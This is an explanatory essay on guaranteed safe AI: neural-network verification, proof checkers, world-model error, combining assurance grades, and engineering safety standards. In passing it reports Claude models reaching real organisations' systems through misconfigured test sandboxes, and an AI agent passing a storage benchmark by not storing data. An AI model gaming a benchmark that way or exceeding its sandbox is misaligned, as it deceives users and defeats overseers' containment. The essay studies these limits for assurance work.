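Better tools also record how each value depends on the original inputs, so that *b* cancels out. They can also split the problem into negative and positive values of *b*. Each half then gives an output range from −3 to 3, which is enough for the proof. Repeated splitting settles any such question eventually, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. For networks made of ReLUs, a very common type of unit, the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

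An annual competition measures how far these tools have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Some of its results were:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
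|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller combined with a learned model of the drone's motion | 275 | The drone is stable | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state | 12 of 12 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets set requirements over ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change the answer | 123 of 200 |
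| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of an image's pixels don't change the answer | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the tool settled every problem about it. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound. The team that supplied the vision transformers had already reduced their layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and the models classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

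The properties being checked matter more than the sizes of the networks. For the warehouse, a result like the one for VGG16 would mean that the network still detects the crouching worker in one camera picture after slight changes to its pixels. It would not cover a picture of the same worker from another angle. The drone problems, whose network has 275 parameters, are closer to guaranteed safe AI because they include a model of how the drone moves. The certificate problems are also encouraging, because the tools proved six certificates valid and found counterexamples to the other six, and learned certificates need this kind of check.

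Computer memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs takes up about 4 gigabytes before verification begins. Splitting the work between two processors halved the peak memory, but for deeper networks it also made the bounds much looser. Another way of splitting the work left the bounds unchanged and saved 34% to 39% of the memory.

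Language models are much harder to verify for all inputs. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, and in the worst case a sound verifier that can only query the model has to try them all. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the prompt.

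Looking inside the model instead has not yet produced sound bounds at scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2's next token stays the same under very small changes to the numbers that represent its input. The method multiplies its calculated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at one size of change, but some of its bounds were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and tests on 150 inputs found no wrong bounds. By the 3/*n* rule, those tests still allow an error rate of up to 2%, so the certification rests on testing. For large language models, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) concludes that existing guarantees cover filters around the model, samples of prompts or records of what it did, and not the network's worst case.

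### V10 and the small checker

Verifiers are complicated programs and make mistakes. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate gave 955, at least partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples.

Some of a verifier's mistakes may go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 of the vision-transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the team that set these problems had removed most of those with counterexamples, and it warned that the rest might not reveal an unsound verifier. The results therefore don't show whether ACT made a real advance or has a bug.

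Requiring a proof that another program can check would resolve this. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. The checker tests each step. Checking requires no ingenuity and doesn't depend on how the proof was found. A longer proof takes longer to check but doesn't need a more complicated checker. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker.

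Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. The proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, the runner-up, which one of the teams created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, but with checkable proofs nobody would have to rely on that record or trust an AI that wrote the proofs.

The remark about a few hundred lines comes from a footnote to V10, and the footnote undermines V10's place at the top of the scale. V10 requires a proof concise enough for people to read, understand and check. But according to the footnote, V9 is sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checker. A short proof doesn't give a smaller bound on risk than a long one, and a person reading it is probably more likely to miss an error than a well-tested checker is. For formal proofs, then, V10 adds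 readability but no further assurance that the conclusion follows from the premises.

A readable proof can still help people spot a bad premise. A checker would accept the cart's proof because the warehouse wall isn't in the model. An engineer who reads the proof sees that B has to stay the same on average in every cell, and may wonder whether it does at the far end of the warehouse. A cart against the wall can't move further away, so it stays put with probability 0.8 and moves nearer with probability 0.2. The average of B after one step is then 0.8B + 0.2 × 4B = 1.6B, so the condition fails in that cell and the proof fails too.

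Few proofs about neural networks will be readable in this way. A talk at the Topos Institute (2025) described proving properties of networks in an interactive theorem prover, where a person guides the proof, as infeasible because networks are massive and have no meaningful parts that a proof could be built around. One way around this is to use the network only to write ordinary software with a proof attached, and to deploy that software instead of the network, as Max Tegmark recommends in the talk *Provably Safe AI*.

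### What remains on trust

Even a small checker could have a bug. Running several checkers written by different people reduces this risk. The hardware could also fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in their hardware. The paper's most ambitious remedy is to build systems from simple sensors, memory and processors, each with its own proof based on physics and a way of revealing tampering.

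The software that runs in the warehouse must also match the object in the proof. Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ can give 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a bound that is sound for the exact network may therefore fail for the deployed one.

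The competition's rules have to deal with the same gap. If a tool submits a counterexample that breaks the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001 in the output, they give full marks both to that tool and to a tool that claims to have proved the property.

Researchers sometimes verify a modified version of a model because the original is too difficult to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) presents a verified component at the scale of GPT-2 that handles closing quotation marks. The researchers built this component and added it to the model, whose own mechanism for this task remains in place and unverified. The paper also acknowledges that its proof applies to exact fractions and doesn't cover every way hardware might round them.

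Some tools can close parts of this gap. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes one that proves that two implementations of a model are equivalent. It took 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 model and just under six minutes for a model with 12 billion parameters. If engineers have verified one implementation but want to run a faster one, a proof like this could extend the verification to the faster one.

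A customer may also want to know that a supplier is running the promised model. *NanoZK* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs to show that a particular model produced a particular output. Checking a proof took 41 seconds for a small 12-layer network, or 4 seconds with 12 parallel threads. The estimate for a network as wide as GPT-2 is six minutes, or 30 seconds in parallel. That is too slow for a cart that must brake within half a second, but an operator could check its records afterwards. None of these tools helps if the 0.2 in the world model is wrong.

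### Certainty or estimates?

Andrew Dickson, who doubted that proofs could apply to physical events, would find guaranteed safe AI more reasonable if its supporters only wanted very rough estimates of failure rates. He believes that most of them instead expect proofs that "guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world.

Ammann calls this a false dichotomy in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and distinguishes three kinds of guarantee:

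- **A yes-or-no proof** establishes that a statement is true, such as that two subsystems never operate at the same time. She gives no level for this kind, but the definition of V9 includes it.
- **A sound bound** establishes that a probability is no higher than some number, such as a 1% chance that a component exceeds 15°C. She places this at V8 to V9.
- **A proof of convergence** establishes that an estimate would become correct with unlimited computation. She places this at V6 to V7.

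Dickson's choice leaves out cases like the cart, whose certificate is a strict mathematical proof that the failure rate is at most 9.5 in ten million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also accepts bounds and convergence in its definition of a guarantee, so the proposal doesn't demand a 0% failure rate, though some supporters may hope for one.

Dickson is closer to right about V6 and V7, where the number available today is an estimate of unknown quality. V8 lies between his two options because it gives an estimate with a known margin. A V8 result that relies on Hoeffding's inequality still has a small chance that the margin is wrong, so it isn't strictly a sound bound, although Ammann groups the two together. A one-in-a-million chance of error hardly matters when the world model is far less certain, and Dickson's stronger objection is to the world model.

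He also suspects that any guarantees will hold only for "short periods of time". Proofs can cover unlimited time, as the cart's certificate does within its model, but Ammann agrees that it is an open question how long guarantees can hold for more complex systems. She suggests verifying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again before the period ends.

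Another option in her post is to pair an advanced controller with a simple backup. The verifier then only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. For the cart, the backup could be a brake, and the verifier would check before each move that the cart could still stop in time. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup would have to land it, and proving that it could would be a large verification problem of its own.

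## How do three levels become one safety claim?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades the world model, the specification and the verifier separately, but gives no general rule for combining the three grades into one claim. The rule below is not from the paper and requires only elementary probability and a complete list of what can go wrong.

### Four ways for harm to happen

Suppose the cart injures someone during a shift. If it kept to its rule, the rule didn't cover that injury. If it broke the rule, there are three possible reasons. The warehouse may have done something that the world model doesn't allow. The verifier may have made a mistake, so that its bound was wrong. Or the model and the verifier were both fine, and this was one of the rare violations that the bound permits. These cases cover every injury, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than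 the sum of their separate chances. Therefore:

chance of harm ≤ model error + verifier error + permitted violations + uncovered harm

The figures in this table are invented, and they describe a more careless warehouse than the one so far.

| Term | Example | Chance per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The cart drifts back from a wall that the model leaves out | 10⁻³ |
| Verifier error | A bug in the proof checker lets a false bound through | 10⁻⁶ |
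| Permitted violations | The cart slips towards the walking area ten times in a row | 10⁻³ |
| Uncovered harm | The cart hits someone who has stepped over the line | 10⁻² |

The total is about 0.012, so the warehouse can claim that the chance of an injury is at most 1.2% per shift. If the engineers then write much better driving software, and the verifier proves that permitted violations have fallen from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, the total falls only to about 0.011. A second rule that halved the uncovered harm would lower the total to about 0.007 without changing the proof about the walking area, as long as the new rule added no comparable errors.

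The sum is valid even if the errors are related. Bad lighting might cause a model error and an uncovered injury on the same shift, in which case the sum counts that shift twice and is too high. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this calculation the sum of doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. Multiplying the confidences instead is safe only under some assumption about how the claims are related, such as independence, which often does not hold. In one of their examples, the program that judges test results has a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is right, but only a 2% chance if the specification is wrong.

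For doubts as small as those in the table, multiplying the confidences gives a total doubt of 1.198% instead of 1.2%, but the difference is greater when the doubts are large. For three claims held with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a combined confidence of at least 0.55 from the sum of doubts and 0.612 from the product. If each claim makes the next more likely, the combined confidence could be 0.761. They no longer recommend the sum for general use, because it makes confidence in the conclusion of a long argument very low.

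Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, ran into this problem with part of an argument that an AI system couldn't help with cyberattacks. The part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each of them. (They also write that the sum of doubts assumes independence, which is a mistake.)

### Where the numbers come from

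The levels don't determine these numbers. The cart's model is W3 whether two people audit it in an afternoon or twenty people audit it for a year, but the twenty are much less likely to have missed the wall. An S3 rule about the walking area leaves little harm uncovered in a warehouse where nobody crosses the line, but a lot where people cross it every hour. Even the number for permitted violations comes from the particular bound the verifier returned, and V9 only describes the kind of bound.

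The numbers also mean different things. Permitted violations are a frequency, the share of shifts in the model that end in the walking area. Model error is mostly a matter of judgement, because the warehouse either has a wall or it doesn't. Bloomfield and Rushby say that confidence in an argument is a subjective judgement, preferably one that several assessors agree on. Adding the terms together therefore gives a degree of belief about harm, which is useful for deciding whether to switch the cart on but is not a measured accident rate. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately for each claim, which distinguishes claims that are probably false from claims with no evidence either way.

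Sometimes people can count a world model's errors afterwards. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review of 141,006 security test runs of Anthropic's Claude models. The testers had assumed that the models couldn't reach the internet. In three runs the test environment was misconfigured, and the models got into the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 47,000, but nobody knew this rate while relying on the assumption.

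A very small proven risk can therefore give a misleading impression. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If *A* means that the report's argument is sound, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(catastrophe | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

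"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Here, failures of theory or model count as model error, and failures of calculation count as verifier error. The paper has no counterpart to uncovered harm, because it considers calculations of the probability of the catastrophe itself. For the cart, the calculated probability is that of entering an area on the floor, which is only a stand-in for hurting someone.

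Their formula is less pessimistic than the four-term sum, which in effect treats harm as certain once the model fails. But it requires an estimate of how dangerous the cart is when the model is wrong, which the model can't provide.

An estimate of a model's error can also go out of date as soon as someone optimises against the model. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The agent made it about six times faster by not storing the data at all. The benchmark used predictable values, so the new program regenerated them on demand. Nobody had written down that a storage program must keep what users give it, and the test data didn't resemble real data. These gaps caused no harm until a search found a program that exploited them. Similarly, if an AI tries thousands of driving programs and keeps the one with the best score, that score may come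 from an error in the warehouse model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes more generally that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. The engineers therefore need to estimate model error for the program they selected, because the figure for typical programs may be far too low.

### One wrong number in the model

The proof about the cart gave a risk of (1/4)¹⁰, or about 9.5 in ten million, assuming that each step takes the cart nearer to the walking area with probability 0.2. If the true probability is 0.3, the risk is (0.3/0.7)¹⁰, or about 2.1 in ten thousand. That is about 220 times the certified figure, even though the proof contains no mistake and the driving software is the same.

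| True chance of moving nearer | True risk, per million | Multiple of the certified risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 209 | 220 |
| 0.40 | 17,300 | 18,000 |

The error grows so quickly because the cart has to move ten cells nearer. Its chance of ever moving one cell nearer rises from 0.25 to about 0.43, a factor of 1.7, and that factor applies once for each cell.

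The argument fails at the certificate, which requires the function B(x) = (1/4)ˣ to stay the same or fall on average at each step. With a chance of 0.3, the average after one step is 0.3 × 4B + 0.7 × B/4, or 1.375B. B therefore rises on average, so the certificate is no longer valid.

The interval model, which allows any chance up to 0.3, would have given a valid bound, as it did for the dusty floor. Its certificate is (3/7)ˣ. The certificate's average stays the same when the chance is exactly 0.3 and falls when the chance is lower, reaching 0.81 of its old value at 0.2, so the proof holds even if the chance changes from one step to the next. The bound of 2.1 in ten thousand is above the warehouse's limit, so this model replaces an unnoticed model error with a larger number of permitted violations, which the engineers can at least see and reduce.

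If the engineers are nearly sure of the 0.2, the formula from Ord and colleagues gives a more moderate answer. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the true figure is 0.3 adds about 0.2 per million, for a total risk of about 1.2 per million. But a 1-in-1,000 chance that there is a wall, in a warehouse where the cart runs forever, adds 1,000 per million, because the added risk depends as much on how wrong the model might be as on how likely it is to be wrong.

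### Errors that build up over time

The special case that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does work out is in a footnote. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved that the system satisfies the specification in the model, then according to the footnote it should satisfy it in reality with probability at least

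(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 10⁻⁵, the guarantee is about 0.90 after 10,000 steps and 0.37 after 100,000. If the cart takes one step a second, an eight-hour shift has 28,800 steps, so the guarantee for a full shift is only 0.75.

The product depends on an assumption not stated in the footnote: the chance that the model fails at the next step is at most ε, however the run has gone so far. Independence between the steps would be enough. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the product can be wrong. Suppose the model leaves out a side door that opens exactly once in every 100,000 steps, at a random moment. The chance that it opens at any given step is 10⁻⁵, but it is certain to open during those 100,000 steps. Without the assumption, only the union bound remains, which is the same adding-up rule as before and gives at least 1 − *n*ε.

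| How the errors occur | Model right for 10,000 steps | Model right for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Exactly once, at a random step (the side door) | 0.90 | 0 |
| At every step or none, because one cart in 100,000 has the wrong wheels | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |

The product is too high for the side door and far too low for the wheels.

It is also unclear what it means for a probabilistic model to be "wrong" at a step. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a related result that avoids this problem. It measures the overlap between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and adding these up. If the overlap is at least 1 − δ from every state, then after *t* steps the model's distribution and the real one still overlap by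 at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. The condition covers every state, so it holds whichever state the earlier steps lead to. Older proofs added the errors from each step instead, so their total kept growing even after it exceeded the largest possible difference between the two distributions.

For the cart, the model's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 and the real ones are 0.3 and 0.7, so the overlap is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The guaranteed overlap falls to 0.35 after ten steps and about 0.005 after fifty. By then the bound is almost useless, although the true risk is only 2.1 in ten thousand, exactly the figure the interval model gave. Bounds like (1 − ε)ⁿ therefore suit a model that is nearly always right and occasionally fails badly. Widening the range works much better when a number in the model is always slightly off.

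The requirement is strict even for rare failures. To keep model error below the warehouse's limit of one in 100,000 per shift, ε would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one surprise in 100,000 shifts. Showing this by observing the warehouse would take 300,000 shifts without a surprise, which is the amount of testing the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. The evidence for such a small ε has to come from another source, such as the laws of physics or the fact that a side door is locked.

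### Which levels fit together

Some triples don't describe a possible claim. A V9 proof needs a formal specification, because a proof has to end in a precise statement, and the opinions of human judges at S1 don't provide one. An S2 rule is a borderline case. A language model computes a mathematical function, so someone could in principle prove what its output will be. But the proof would have to cover the model's inner workings, and it would still show only that the cart passes the language model's check.

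A proof about a W0 system can cover its inputs and outputs, but not outcomes. Real driving tests measure injuries directly, without a model. But using last year's tests to predict next year's injuries requires assuming that next year will be similar, and at W0 nobody has written that assumption down.

*Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the actions that an AI agent may send through a fixed interface, whatever goals the AI inside it has. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to affect the outside world, so the paper recommends combining the proof with a sandbox. The proof doesn't cover properties such as truthfulness, because they depend on what the agent's messages mean.

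A narrow claim like this can occasionally be complete. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the right answer for each is beyond dispute, so a proof can leave no model error and no uncovered harm. That applies only to the arithmetic, and a claim that the circuit won't overheat would need a model of heat.

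The world model must also represent whatever the specification mentions. If the warehouse model has no people on the cart's side of the line, the rule "never hit anyone on this side" is trivially true in that model, and a verifier will prove it. *Containment Verification* found a similar weakness in its own process, which could accept a proof even when part of the safety property was true only because it never applied. The paper recommends an extra check for such cases before the final verification.

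These constraints mean that a better specification can weaken the overall claim. Adding a rule about people reduces uncovered harm, but the model must then predict what people do, so model error may rise by more than uncovered harm falls. The extra rule would not make the cart itself more dangerous. The engineers can report both the simple proof about the walking area and the more doubtful one about people.

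### Several levels in one system

The paper allows different levels within one system. The cart's braking is an example. The cart will be stationary before anyone touches it if four things are true:

- The software sends a stop command whenever the sensor reports somebody within two metres. This is a fact about the code and holds in every possible world, so it is W5.
- The brakes stop the cart within half a second. Engineers have tested the brakes and audited the model of them, so it is W3.
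- Nobody moves faster than three metres per second. This is an audited limit, also W3.
- The sensor notices everyone within two metres. The evidence comes from a learned simulator of what the sensor detects, so it is W1.

Suppose the chance per shift that the claim fails is zero for the software, 10⁻⁶ for the brakes, 10⁻⁴ for the speed limit and 10⁻³ for the sensor. The sum is about 0.0011, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the sensor. Proving the brake model from the laws of physics would barely change the sum.

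Calling this system W1 would be fair, since all four links have to hold. But if its only W1 component were a network that predicts delivery times, the label would be misleading, because a late delivery doesn't injure anyone. Listing a level for each link is much more informative than giving the whole system one W level.

The components' assumptions also have to match. If the engineers tested the brakes with loads of up to 200 kilograms and the software accepts loads of 300, both components can meet their specifications and the cart can still roll into someone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends splitting the overall proof into smaller obligations for the components, joined by contracts that state what each component may assume about the others. It notes that some AI components have no formal specification, and describes work on inferring the contracts automatically.

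One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks that guaranteeing the modules and the connections between them is straightforward engineering. If so, the only errors left in the four-term sum would be model error, which lies between the world and the model, and uncovered harm, which lies between the world and the specification.

### Monitors, backups and short horizons

A runtime monitor changes the claim because a model error no longer has to lead to harm. Suppose the monitor notices nine out of ten model errors in time, and the backup brings the cart to safety in 99 out of 100 of those cases. Model error's contribution falls from 0.001 to 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.00011. In the careless warehouse the total is still about 0.011, because the monitor does not reduce uncovered harm.

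The figure of nine out of ten needs its own evidence. Krentsel and colleagues suggest writing a monitor for every important assumption that people can observe, but warn that monitors based on the same documents as the system may omit the same things. For example, if nobody thought of the wall when writing the model, it probably has no monitor either.

Monitors can also be too slow. Suppose a monitor is designed to detect when the chance of the cart moving nearer to the walking area rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and it raises an alarm when at least 100 of the last 400 moves were towards the area. It gives a false alarm only about 1% of the time at 0.2 and misses the change only about 1% of the time at 0.3. But at 0.3, a cart that does reach the area from ten cells away takes only 25 moves on average, so the monitor would detect the dusty floor long after the accident.

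Watching the cart's position is better. Suppose a simple backup brakes whenever the cart is one cell from the area and holds the cart there until somebody resets it. If the brake fails once in 10,000 uses, the risk of the cart entering the area is at most one in 10,000 per run, even if the driving software steers the cart straight towards it. The claim now depends only on the position sensor and the brake, not on the driving software or the model of slipping.

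If the engineers also trust the model that allows a chance of up to 0.3, they can multiply the brake's failure rate by the probability that the cart reaches the last cell. That probability is (3/7)⁹, or about one in 2,000, so the combined risk would be about five in 100 million. The multiplication is valid only if the brake still fails just once in 10,000 uses when the cart has slipped that far, and it may fail more often then, because dust that makes the wheels slip may also make the locked wheels slide.

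Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make this kind of protection their main strategy. They consider guaranteed safe AI speculative, and would surround AI components with simpler guards and backups, which can give strong assurance for a whole system while assuming little about the AI. They acknowledge that many guards need AI themselves to perceive their surroundings, and would guard those with simpler ones until the last layer is conventional engineering. This works for the cart because a line on the floor is easy to detect, but a self-driving car that has to recognise pedestrians can't avoid AI so easily.

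The two approaches differ less than the word "speculative" suggests, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also calls for backups. In its example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller core specification and its own world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The car therefore has two triples, one for normal driving and one for the backup, and only the second applies in an emergency.

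Shortening the horizon and verifying again at the end of each period doesn't reduce the total risk by itself. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a horizon of 100 steps, the model stays right with probability 0.999, but 100,000 steps contain 1,000 such periods, and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is again about 0.37. Shorter horizons help if each approval uses new information, such as a fresh measurement of the cart's position and of the dust. The verifier also has to finish before the period ends, so a shorter horizon makes each check easier but leaves less time for it.

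### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, doubts that the three-part framework achieves much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

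One of the talk's examples is a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that prove their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote both that proposal and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the comments on Ammann's post that the proposal was for something much simpler. For example, a biosafety board would list safe sequences, and the machine would only have to be unable to make anything else.

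This moves the difficult biology to the board, and the engineers' proof doesn't cover harm that results from mistakes in the board's list. But the move is useful because biologists can take their time over the list and other people can check it, while the engineers prove something about the machine without needing any biology.

The paper again replies that a world model makes explicit the assumptions that any approach has to make. Ammann adds that it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones. A regulator can challenge an explicit assumption, and an engineer who reads "the floor extends forever" will object. However, Krentsel and colleagues point out that adding detail to a model only moves its boundary, and reasoning inside the model can't show that nothing important lies outside it.

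In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but wrote that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", which sounds unconditional, but not of the approach itself, because the proof limits permitted violations and the monitor is meant to catch model errors.

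The value of Hatfield-Dodds's advice depends on which terms are largest. In the careless warehouse, model error and uncovered harm make up 0.011 of the 0.012, and threat modelling is a good way to discover walls and people who step over lines. More proof would be a waste of money there. But threat modelling can't show how often a powerful AI system will break a rule that everyone has already thought of, and if nobody understands how the system works, permitted violations could be the largest term. Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety probably has flaws, and that powerful AI will find them. If he is right, developers of such systems need proof as well as threat modelling.

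## What rules do engineering standards use to grade and combine assurance?

Engineers graded assurance long before anyone proposed scales for AI. The standards for cars and industrial equipment also have rules for combining the grades of several components, which the W, S and V scales lack.

### ISO 26262: splitting a requirement in two

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in cars. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and give each resulting safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. Level D is for the most serious risks and demands the most rigorous development. A rating of QM, for "quality management", is below A and means a company's ordinary quality process is enough.

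Every component that has to meet a requirement inherits its level. Developing a complicated component to level D is expensive, so the standard lets engineers split a requirement between two components at lower levels. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011) sets out the permitted splits, which it calls ASIL decomposition:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
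| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts always add up to the original. Engineers may also split a requirement more than once, so a single D requirement could become four A requirements. A second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), replaced the first and still contains a clause on decomposition.

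When a requirement is split between two components, each must satisfy the whole original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Without that independence, both keep the original level. Two copies of the same device or program generally don't qualify as independent, because they have the same design faults. Splitting a requirement doesn't change the numerical targets for random hardware failures.

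Suppose the cart had to follow these rules, and "never enter the walking area" were a D requirement. The engineers could develop the driving software to QM and a separate brake controller to D. The brake controller would have to keep the cart out of the area whatever the driving software did. If they ran two copies of the driving software instead, both would have to meet D.

Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, work through a similar case, a car motor that must not start by mistake at high speed. They first consider adding a speed check to the software on the main processor, but the check would share an operating system and memory with the rest of the software, so one fault could disable both. They instead put the check on a simple separate chip that has its own clock and power supply and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. But they warn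 that demonstrating independence sometimes takes too much work to justify the savings.

One of their alternatives gives the main processor level C and the simple chip level A, because the chip may be left over from an earlier design. The standard, published nine months after their talk, recommends the reverse, with the higher level going to the safety mechanism because it is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects.

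That recommendation suits AI systems, because nobody knows how to develop a large neural network to level D. Adding redundancy to the AI component itself is harder. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes using at least three machine-learning components, each with a different type of model, different training data and a different development team, but concludes that each one may still have to meet the original level unless engineers can use decomposition.

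### IEC 61508: one level up at most

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. The Safety Integrity Levels in IEC 61508 run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each step up reduces the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten.

IEC 61508 separately grades what a component has achieved. Hardware wears out at fairly predictable rates, but design mistakes don't cause failures at predictable rates, so nobody can put a number on them, as Reeve (2014) explains in *Systematic Capability for Elements*. The standard instead gives a component a *systematic capability* from SC 1 to SC 4. A temperature sensor with SC 2, for example, was developed rigorously enough to be used at SIL 2, provided that its users follow the safety manual.

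When components back each other up, the combination gets the lowest SC among them plus one. Three SC 2 components therefore reach SC 3, and adding a fourth doesn't help. Microchip's *Rationale* adds that engineers can use a component this way only once, so they can't combine two pairs of SC 1 components into SC 2 subsystems and then combine those into an SC 3 system. The car standard does allow repeated splitting.

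The rule applies only if a design fault in one component can't cause a failure unless another component also has a fault. Engineers have to support this claim by analyzing common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or a shared misunderstanding of the requirements.

The limit of one level is cautious. If two components each failed once in 100 uses and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 uses. That is an improvement of two levels, but the standard allows only one. It is stricter still for unequal components, since SC 1 plus SC 2 gives SC 2, which the better component already had.

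When the standard has no numbers to add, it uses the lower grade, so a good result in one respect doesn't make up for a bad one in another. In one of Reeve's examples, three components in parallel have enough spare hardware for SIL 4 but only enough systematic capability for SIL 3, so the subsystem is SIL 3. The engineers must then add up the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic and the part that acts, such as a valve, and check that the total is within the limit.

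### Grades for evidence, simulations and proofs

The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, separate the strength of an evaluation from the claim being evaluated. The developer writes a *security target*, which lists what the product protects, which threats it resists and what it assumes about its surroundings. Evaluators then check the product against that document at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels:

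| Level | What the evaluation establishes about the product |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design, and tested |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design, and tested |

The levels grade the depth of the evaluation, so even a very narrow claim can receive a high level. A security target for the cart might contain only the claim that nobody without a password can change its speed limit, and the assumption that every employee with a password is honest. An EAL7 certificate for that claim would be no evidence that the cart avoids people. A V9 proof of a minor S3 rule has the same weakness, so a V level means little without the rule it refers to.

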